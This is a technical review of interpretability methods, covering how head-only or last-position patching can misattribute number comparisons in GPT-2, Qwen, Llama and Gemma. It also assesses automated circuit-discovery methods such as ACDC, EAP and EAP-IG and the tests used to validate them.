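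## How a study of attention heads alone can miss the part that computes

An attention head that passes a number to an MLP can affect the answer as much as the MLP that compares the number with another. If researchers rank only the heads by their effect on the answer, they may conclude that this head makes the comparison.

### A toy case

Suppose a model has to say whether a number $x$ is greater than 5. One head copies $x$ to the last position, an MLP there makes the comparison, and the logits depend only on the MLP:

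$$h = x, \qquad m = \mathrm{ReLU}(h-5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(h-6), \qquad D = 4m - 2$$

For a whole number $x$, $m$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than 5 and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The clean prompt contains 8 and the corrupted prompt contains 3.

| Patch in the clean run | $h$ | $m$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Head | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Head, with the MLP frozen at its clean output | 3 | 1 | 2 |
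| MLP | 8 | 0 | −2 |

Patching the head changes a clear "yes" to an equally clear "no". Its total effect is 4, the whole difference between the two prompts, but its direct effect is zero. If the MLP is frozen, patching the head changes nothing, so the head affects the answer only through the MLP. A ranking of heads by total effect would still put it first, with 100%, and could lead researchers to mislabel it the greater-than head.

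The freezing test shows only that the head acts through the MLP. It would give the same result if the head made the comparison and the MLP passed it on. To find out which one makes the comparison, we can patch from a prompt that contains 7, for which the answer is also "yes". The head's output changes from 8 to 7 while the MLP's output stays at 1, so the head carries the number and the MLP carries the result of the comparison. Stolfo and colleagues used the same kind of test for addition when they patched between sums with equal answers.

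Looking at the head's output can also mislead. If every prompt contains either 3 or 8, the output takes two values, one for each answer. A plot of the output would separate "yes" from "no" perfectly, even though the head has only copied a number.

### Searches that leave the MLPs running

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, developed a fast way to find circuits and tested it on GPT-2 small's year task. The method splits a head's output into its average over corrupted prompts and the deviation from that average. It follows both parts through the network and scores the head by the size of the deviation, relative to the rest, at the logits. The heads with the highest scores join the circuit and become the targets of the next round.

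The method can handle MLPs, but the group searched only for heads so that it could compare its results with earlier work. The score also combines direct and indirect effects, so a head gets credit for whatever the MLPs do with its output. In the toy case, the copying head would get all the credit.

To test a circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average and left all twelve MLPs unchanged. The table shows the probability difference, the measure Hanna and colleagues introduced for this task.

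| What runs normally | Probability difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.817 | 99.2% |
| Hanna and colleagues' heads, all MLPs | 0.768 | 98.9% |
| Hanna and colleagues' circuit, most MLPs ablated | 0.727 | not given |
| Heads found by the new method, all MLPs | 0.761 | 98.1% |
| No heads, all MLPs | −2.095 | 0% |

About 5.5% of the heads are therefore enough to preserve most of GPT-2's performance, as long as the MLPs are intact. This result helps identify which heads deliver the start year, but it doesn't show where the comparison happens, because the score would be just as high if the heads made the comparison themselves. Other experiments on the same task show that MLPs 9 to 11 produce the greater-than pattern.

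Hsu and colleagues say that their circuit isn't directly comparable with the original one, which leaves out most of the MLPs. The 0.727 figure equals the result of Hanna and colleagues' path-patching test, so it may not come from the same kind of ablation as the other rows. The difference of 0.041 between the two versions of that circuit is therefore only a rough measure of what the extra MLPs add.

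The last row must be an error, because a difference between two probabilities can't be lower than −1, and the same −2.095 appears in the results for an unrelated task about Python code. Faithfulness is measured from that baseline, so the new circuit's faithfulness would be 98.1% with a baseline of −2.095 but 93.1% with a baseline of 0.

The method also recovered the heads of three published circuits with an average AUC of 97%. For the year task, the reference list contained eight heads and no MLPs, so this score can't show whether a method finds the components that compare the years.

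*Failure by Interference* (2025) uses the same kind of circuit to study how models close brackets in code. Each circuit includes all the MLP layers plus the most important heads, counted separately at each position. For the simplest version of the task, a circuit with one head at one position reached a faithfulness of 0.96 in GPT-2 small. That circuit also includes all twelve MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in the model's layers.

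The reverse problem arises when researchers search only for neurons. Naganna and colleagues ablated only late neurons in their arithmetic study, but their baseline for zero faithfulness was a model with every head and neuron ablated. A circuit with no late neurons could therefore score above zero, because the score includes what the heads and early layers contribute.

### Looking only at the last position

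Bhardia and colleagues conclude that attention heads in Qwen models create the "greater than" signal, while Llama and Gemma work differently. Their clean prompts have the form "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and the corrupted prompts swap the two numbers, which changes the answer from yes to no. They patched each head's clean output into the corrupted run, only at the last position, and measured how much of the logit difference returned.

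They also plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most, to find the first layer where the "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups.

| Model | Strongest head | Its effect | Next head's effect | Answers separate before that layer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | no |
| Qwen3-1.7B | layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | no |
| Qwen3-4B | layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | no |
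| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | no |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | partly, from layer 18 |

(For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's text names head 5, but its tables and plots give head 15.)

In the Qwen models, the two groups overlap in the residual stream entering the strongest head's layer but are separate in the stream leaving it and in the head's own output. Adding more of the head's main direction shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", often by enough to change the answer. Bhardia and colleagues infer that these heads produce the signal instead of amplifying an existing one.

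This inference has two gaps. First, a plot of two directions shows only the largest variation. The answer could already be present in a direction with less variation, and a linear probe on the full vector might find it there.

The other gap is that the answer could already exist at an earlier position. A head that copied it to the last position would produce the reported pattern, with no separation before its layer and clear separation after it.

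There is evidence for such a result in a closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hindupur and colleagues found that it compares two numbers in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15, at the second number's position. When they gave it three numbers, the answer reached the last position mainly in layer 20. Patching the residual stream at the last position recovered 0.09 of the effect just before that layer and 0.55 after it. Bhardia and colleagues' four strongest heads in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 18 and 20, shortly after the layers where the Instruct version finishes comparing.

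The heads may therefore be reading a finished comparison, but neither study tested this. The two studies used different questions and numbers of different lengths, and one model is an instruction-tuned version of the other. A model could compare numbers in different places depending on whether it has to name the larger one or answer yes or no.

The heads might also do part of the comparison. Suppose a head adds the first number and subtracts the second along the same direction. Its output is then a rough difference, which is enough to tell which number is larger in most pairs, because two random four-digit numbers are about 3,000 apart on average. Later MLPs could turn this difference into a sharp decision. The steering results fit this account, because the model's preference shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Bhardia and colleagues also note that the heads seem to contribute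 additively, without a hard threshold.

A third possibility is that the heads produce the answer "yes" from a comparison made earlier. Every prompt in the study uses the ">" sign, so "yes" always means that the first number is larger. Prompts with "<" would separate the answer "yes" from the first number being larger.

### An experiment that would decide

We can test whether the Qwen heads read a finished result by patching between prompts for which the two explanations predict different answers. One such pair is "Is 1923 > 1987?" (no) and "Is 8210 > 3400?" (yes). We copy the residual stream after layer 15 of the 7B model from the second prompt into the first, at every position from the second number up to but not including the last one.

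If the heads fetch a finished result from these positions, the model should now answer yes. If they instead fetch 1923 and 3400, each from its own position, and compare them, the answer should stay no.

A "yes" would need one more test. The copied positions may also contain a copy of 8210, so the heads could fetch both numbers from there and make the comparison themselves. To rule this out, we can make the copy before layer 14's MLP and freeze the outputs of the layer 14 and 15 MLPs at these positions to their values from the first prompt. If the answer changes back to "no", the comparison depends on those MLPs. Freezing the credited heads as well would show whether the result reaches the output through them.

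The same experiment could test how much the model families differ. In Llama and Gemma, the last position already holds the answer before the strongest head's layer, so Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the head passes on an existing signal. But all the models might compare the numbers at the second number's position and differ only in when they move the result to the last position.

The claim that the effect is spread over more heads in Llama than in Qwen2.5-7B is also doubtful. Llama's strongest head has 2.6 times the effect of its next strongest, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. The contrast with Qwen2.5-7B holds better for Gemma, where the top heads have small and similar effects.

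### When a head's effect depends on the rest of the model

Even a search that covers every position can rank heads misleadingly, because a head's measured effect depends on what the other components are doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this as

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$$

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction (INT) is the difference between them. If $Y$ is the model's performance and $M$ the component, then

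$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupt, clean } M} - Y_{\text{clean, corrupt } M} + Y_{\text{corrupt}}$$

Suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and an MLP combines them. If the MLP adds 4 to the logit difference only when it receives both signals, one head has these effects:

| What the MLP needs | NIE of one head | PIE of one head | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
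| Both signals | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Either signal | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The heads do exactly the same thing in both rows, so the sign of the interaction depends only on the MLP.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero if everything after the component is linear, apart from an added constant. A large interaction is therefore a sign that something nonlinear later in the model combines the head's output with other information. That could be an MLP, but it could also be attention or layer normalisation. The absence of an interaction does not rule out such a computation. In the toy case with one head, noising and denoising both give 4, even though the MLP makes the comparison.

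To see how much this matters, they ranked all the heads of several models by NIE and by PIE. On the year task, the rank correlation between the two lists (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and only 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. On a grammar task whose clean and corrupted prompts differed in a single word, it was 0.996. Interactions tend to be larger when the two prompts produce more different activations.

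These correlations cover every head, including the many that hardly affect the task, and the order of such heads is unimportant. A low correlation therefore doesn't mean that the top heads are completely different. But the well-studied circuit for completing a sentence with the right name shows that important heads can move a long way:

| Head in GPT-2 small | PIE | Rank by PIE | NIE | Rank by NIE |
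|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, copies the right name | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| 5.5, detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |

A study that used only noising would underrate head 9.9, and one that used only denoising would almost miss head 5.5.

Ablating one MLP at a time can also understate its importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs that prepare the start year in the year task. They measured performance by the difference between the average logits of possible and impossible years. It fell by 0.374 without MLP 1, by 0.517 without MLP 2, and by 1.107 without both, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other. This differs from the chain that Hanna and colleagues described, in which removing one MLP should reduce the next one's contribution.

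### Backups and counterweights

This kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs on ordinary text. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports ablating individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head had contributed directly. The repair was partial, and its strength varied.

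Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads contribute to the name task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs to prevent this rise, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

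Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler mechanism that could make backup heads seem to switch on when the main heads fail. Suppose one component adds 4 to the right answer's logit and a later one always subtracts half of whatever the first adds, for a total of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 4. Half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although the second component followed the same rule throughout.

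A full ablation can't distinguish such a counterweight from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually in four language models that judged whether statements were true. A backup should stay the same until the change reaches some point, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. They looked at 81 later components, which were neurons and other directions in the models' weights. For 68 of them, a straight line with a clear slope fitted the response, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at others, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights.

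*Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task, where other components make up for a removed one, to two heads that normally lower the right name's logit. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs lower the logit of the model's top prediction. If removing a head weakens that prediction, the MLPs may subtract less from it, which would make the head look less important than it was. A study limited to heads would miss the MLPs' compensation and therefore the reason for the small effect.

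Ahmad and colleagues didn't show that every backup is a counterweight. They chose the components they studied partly because those components' output vectors favoured or suppressed words for true and false, and the straight-line pattern didn't hold for very large changes in the signal. Nobody has tested the greater-than circuit for counterweights in the same way.

### Checks that catch these errors

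Each error calls for a different check:

| Conclusion | Check |
|---|---|
| A head makes the comparison, because patching it changes the answer | Freeze the later MLPs, and patch between prompts with different numbers but the same answer |
| A few heads are the whole circuit, because they preserve performance | Ablate the MLPs outside the circuit as well |
| The comparison happens at the last position, because the answer first appears there | Patch and probe every position from the second number onwards |
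| A head is unimportant, because removing it does little | Denoise it, and ablate it again after removing other components |

Running the freezing test in reverse also helps. In the toy case, copying the MLP's clean output into the corrupted run changes the answer from "no" to "yes", even though the head still supplies a 3. Hindupur and colleagues ran both tests on Qwen. They froze individual MLPs and attention layers while patching the numbers, and also patched in only the clean outputs of selected MLPs.

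Their study also shows why patching one head alone is sometimes not enough. Patching a single head into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect, so they restored information about the other numbers at the same time. Without this step, they might have dismissed the head that carries information about the first number to the second.

A search over all positions can still produce a manageable circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the same component at different positions as separate nodes. On the year task, this gave circuits with far fewer connections than those from a search that ignored position, and they were about as faithful.

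Conclusions from a test that covers only one position should be limited to that position. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes such a test on a Qwen model that learns labels from examples in the prompt. The researchers kept 189 heads at the last step and replaced the others there, which made the model's preference for the right label stronger than normal (0.89 instead of 0.55 on one type of label). Because all earlier positions ran normally, the study presents this kind of test as evidence only about the computation at the last step.

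Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads, and looking for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the normal model. They tested only attention heads, but in a number task the search should also include MLPs or groups of neurons, since one MLP can compensate for another.

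## Automated circuit search and tests of circuits

Hanna, Liu and Variengien found the greater-than circuit by hand, through a series of path-patching experiments. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, and larger models have far more, so researchers wrote programs to search for circuits. Several researchers tested their programs on the year task because they could compare the results with the published circuit.

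### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the model's full graph $G$ and works backwards from the logits. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one by one and replaces what each carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. If $H$ is the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the same graph without the connection being tested, ACDC removes the connection for good when

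$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the reduced model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, and is 0 when they are identical. A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

On the year task, ACDC kept 68 connections. All of them belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found, and they cover all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 connections in the version used for this comparison, so ACDC left out about three quarters of them. Some of the omitted connections may be among those that Shi and colleagues later found unnecessary.

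The order in which ACDC tests connections can change the circuit it returns. Suppose two heads bring the same start year to the last position and either is enough. ACDC tests the first head's connection and removes it because the output doesn't change. Removing the second head's connection would now change the output, so ACDC keeps it. If the search had started with the second head, the circuit would contain the first one instead.

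### Estimating every effect from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated change in performance $M$ is

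$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $x_v$ is the input of $v$. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest scores.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the year task and two others, and on two of the three it matched the published circuits better than ACDC did. However, its estimates of patching effects can be poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large as they should have been.

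A gradient-based score can miss a head that matters, as the previous section's toy model shows. The model decides whether a number is greater than 5. Its logit difference is −2 for numbers up to 5, rises to 2 between 5 and 6, and stays at 2 for larger numbers. At the clean input of 8 the gradient is zero, so the copying head gets a score of zero, even though patching in the corrupted 3 lowers the logit difference by 4. This is a particular risk in number tasks because the output of a sharp comparison is flat almost everywhere.

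Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, correct for flat gradients by averaging the gradient along the path from the corrupted prompt's embeddings $e'$ to the clean prompt's embeddings $e$. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses the score

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial x_v}$$

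In the toy model, the gradient is 4 over one fifth of the interval from 3 to 8 and zero elsewhere, so its average is 0.8. Multiplying this by 3 − 8 = −5 gives −4, the true effect. The estimate depends on the number of points $m$, though. Three points, at about 4.67, 6.33 and 8, would all miss the slope, and the estimate would be zero again. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use five points.

On the year task, small EAP-IG circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP circuits of the same size, and circuits based on real patching effects were not clearly better. The difference between EAP-IG and EAP was much larger for subject-verb agreement, where EAP circuits with fewer than 1,000 connections were useless. The other methods avoided this failure because they gave a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP.

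Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also found that a circuit can contain most of the components in a published circuit and still be unfaithful. So agreement with a hand-made circuit, the measure used in the two earlier papers, is not enough to show that a search has worked.

### How current methods rank

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark for circuit searches. It includes addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, but no greater-than task. Only one of its four models, Llama 3.1 8B, is accurate enough at arithmetic to be worth analysing.

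The benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots it as a curve. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. The table gives arithmetic results from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a competition held on the benchmark.

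| How the search scores the model's parts | Area under the curve | Distance from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | not given | 0.75 |
| Whole components, plain gradients | 0.27 | not given |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.39 | not given |
| Connections, EAP with mean ablation | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Connections, EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Connections, EAP-IG | 0.99 | 0.00 |
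| Connections, EAP-IG with unstable ones filtered out | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The two columns can't come from the same circuits, because a curve whose average distance from 1 is only 0.01 can't have an area of 0.55. Presumably the benchmark selects connections by their positive effect for the first score and by the size of their effect for the second.

EAP-IG looks close to perfect here, but both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Random selection scores 0.75, the same as circuits with no faithfulness up to half the size of the model. If a method's circuits were only half faithful at every size below 1% of the connections, this would worsen its score by only 0.005. The benchmark therefore reveals little about small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand.

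ACDC outperformed EAP-IG in a direct comparison of small circuits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had Pythia-1.4B copy a word from earlier in the prompt. ACDC's circuits, with about 2.8% of the connections, got 88% of the answers right, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size got 2%. The researchers point out that ranking each connection separately can select pieces that don't join up. It is unknown whether the gap is this large for arithmetic.

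### Choices that change the verdict

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the year task with different performance measures and types of ablation. The table shows the AUC for how well ACDC separated the parts of the published circuit from the rest of GPT-2 small.

| Measure and ablation | Connections | Whole components |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, corrupted prompts | 0.853 | 0.890 |
| KL divergence, zero ablation | 0.701 | 0.887 |
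| Probability difference, corrupted prompts | 0.461 | 0.766 |
| Probability difference, zero ablation | 0.491 | 0.783 |

The successful search with 68 connections used the probability difference, which gave the worst results in this table. ACDC can therefore do well at one threshold but badly over the whole range. Another method in the same comparison, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, scored 0.806 with corrupted prompts and 0.163 with zero ablation.

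Optimal ablation, a more recent alternative, replaces a component's output with the constant that reduces performance least, so that the remaining damage comes from lost information and not from an unusual input. Arad and colleagues give no arithmetic results for it. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP's distance from the full model was 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with corrupted prompts. This comparison favors corrupted prompts, because the benchmark uses them to test every circuit, whatever the search used. On the other score, optimal ablation did much better than mean ablation, with 0.95 against 0.29.

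Evaluations can also be too lenient about connections. Many studies select particular connections but then keep the selected components' entire output when testing the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections of one incomplete circuit in Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was 85 percentage points lower than under the lenient test. Other studies divide the model more finely. For example, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits every head and MLP into separate directions and searches among those, with the year task as one of its tests.

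ACDC and EAP normally treat a component as one node at all token positions. Conmy and colleagues note that this hides the fact that one head in the Python task does different jobs at two positions. Merging positions can also hide the main result in number tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, such a search could return the right heads and MLPs without showing that the comparison happens at the second number's position. The position-aware search described earlier avoids this problem.

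### Training and model size

Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for completing names and for continuing ordered series through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithms were stable, although the components that carried them out changed. A description of a circuit's algorithm may therefore stay accurate for longer than a list of its heads and MLPs.

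Circuits for the same task can also become less alike during training. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each prompt at many points in the training of OLMo-2-1B. The circuits for different prompts were most alike in the first 32 billion tokens and diverged afterward. The model performed at about chance for most of its training, so it is hard to tell what this means for tasks a model has mastered.

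### Circuits that are not specific to their task

Removing an addition circuit should harm addition more than it harms grammar or general knowledge. Li and Subramani tested this with six tasks, including addition, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They scored components with EAP-IG on 1,000 prompts per task and built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. They set each circuit to zero and compared the damage to its task with the average damage to that task from removing each of the other five circuits.

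| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were nearly the same for every prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were specific to their task but varied from prompt to prompt. The bag-of-heuristics account predicts this variation for addition, since a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has no role in 12 + 9.

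The circuits have low specificity mainly because they share MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. Finding an MLP in an addition circuit is therefore weak evidence that the MLP performs addition. The circuits also depend heavily on the search method. Two methods gave circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23 on average (1 means identical), whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

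The figure of 0.7 points may overstate the problem. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so two ablations that both destroy the model look equally harmful, even if one targets the task more precisely. Addition was also a partial exception. Li and Subramani applied a stricter rule, under which a component had to appear for every prompt. They then compared pairs of circuits and removed only the components that were in the addition circuit and not in the other one. This cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the equivalent components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

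Circuits made of connections may be more task-specific than circuits made of components. In GPT-2 small, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, with corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit. The circuits for years, prices and number sequences worked well on each other's prompts, but faithfulness was near zero for most pairs of unrelated tasks. This result is compatible with Li and Subramani's because it tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, while their ablations test whether it is necessary. For example, an MLP can be necessary for both addition and grammar but receive different inputs for each.

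### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task to test whether a model has two mechanisms when two searches return different circuits. In this task, the model sees a random series of words followed by the beginning of the same series, and has to give the next word. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

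The circuits differed by band, and those for rarer words were usually larger. But connections that ACDC found for only one band improved performance on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that one. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. The researchers call such differences "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised, but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

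Much of the difference was due to chance. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same band, yet each circuit worked about as well on another run's prompts as on its own. The likely cause, as in the example of the two heads, is that several routes are good enough. A search that removes connections one at a time keeps only some of these routes, and a small change in the prompts can change which ones remain.

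The method can detect real differences. The group trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and their tests correctly identified two mechanisms. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models, they again found different circuits that worked on each other's prompts. They did not study arithmetic or look for specialisation at particular token positions or inside components.

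So finding separate circuits for small and large numbers, or for sums with and without carries, would not by itself show that a model uses two methods. Similarly, Bhardia and colleagues found that model families compare numbers with different circuits, but this does not by itself show that the families use different methods. Circuits from different models can't simply be swapped to test this.

### Misjudged components in models that sort

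Sorting requires comparing numbers, so it is a useful test of whether a ranking of components finds the ones that matter. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten transformers with four layers and four heads per layer to sort lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. He ranked the heads and MLPs by the size of their weight gradients and compared this ranking with the accuracy lost when he ablated each one. The rank correlation was only 0.27, compared with 0.72 for models that reversed lists.

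Many heads in the early layers ranked near the top by gradient, although ablating one of them seemed to do little. On average, removing a single component of this group lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8 points, and by between 10 and 73 points in individual models.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single ablations predict, but this compares the loss from ablating a group with the loss from ablating one component. About 35 heads met his criterion across the ten models, or three to four per model. If these were the heads ablated together, their separate losses would add up to roughly 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum. That is still strong evidence that the components can stand in for one another.

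Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. For sorting, the joint result suggests almost the opposite, because the group is important and the single ablations failed to show it. Gradients did undervalue some heads in the last layer. Ye's gradients also measure sensitivity to changes in the weights, whereas EAP estimates the effect of swapping activations, so the low correlation doesn't measure how often EAP fails.

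### What a claim about a number circuit should show

The 2023 standard was a small set of components that preserved most of the model's performance. That a circuit passes this test no longer shows that it is the model's only way of doing the task, or that its parts do arithmetic. A study that claims to have found an addition circuit should now provide more:

- **Its settings.** The measure, the ablation, the circuit's size and the treatment of token positions can each decide the result. The main finding should hold for at least two kinds of ablation, with only the selected connections left intact.
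- **A control with the same numbers.** The model could repeat the second number instead of adding it to the first. Components that matter equally for both tasks probably read or carry numbers. Those that matter only for the sum are candidates for the adder.
- **Repeated searches.** New prompts and other ranges of numbers show which connections recur. Where the circuits differ, running each one on the other's prompts shows whether the difference matters.
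- **Ablations of groups.** Components that seem unimportant one at a time need testing together, MLPs included.
- **Evidence from inside the MLPs.** Whole MLPs turn up in the circuits for almost any task, so a claim that one of them adds or compares has to identify the neurons or directions that do it.

The last two demands conflict in practice. Neurons are specific enough to separate addition from other tasks, but different sums use different neurons, so researchers have to explain a whole population of neurons, not just the few active on their example prompts.
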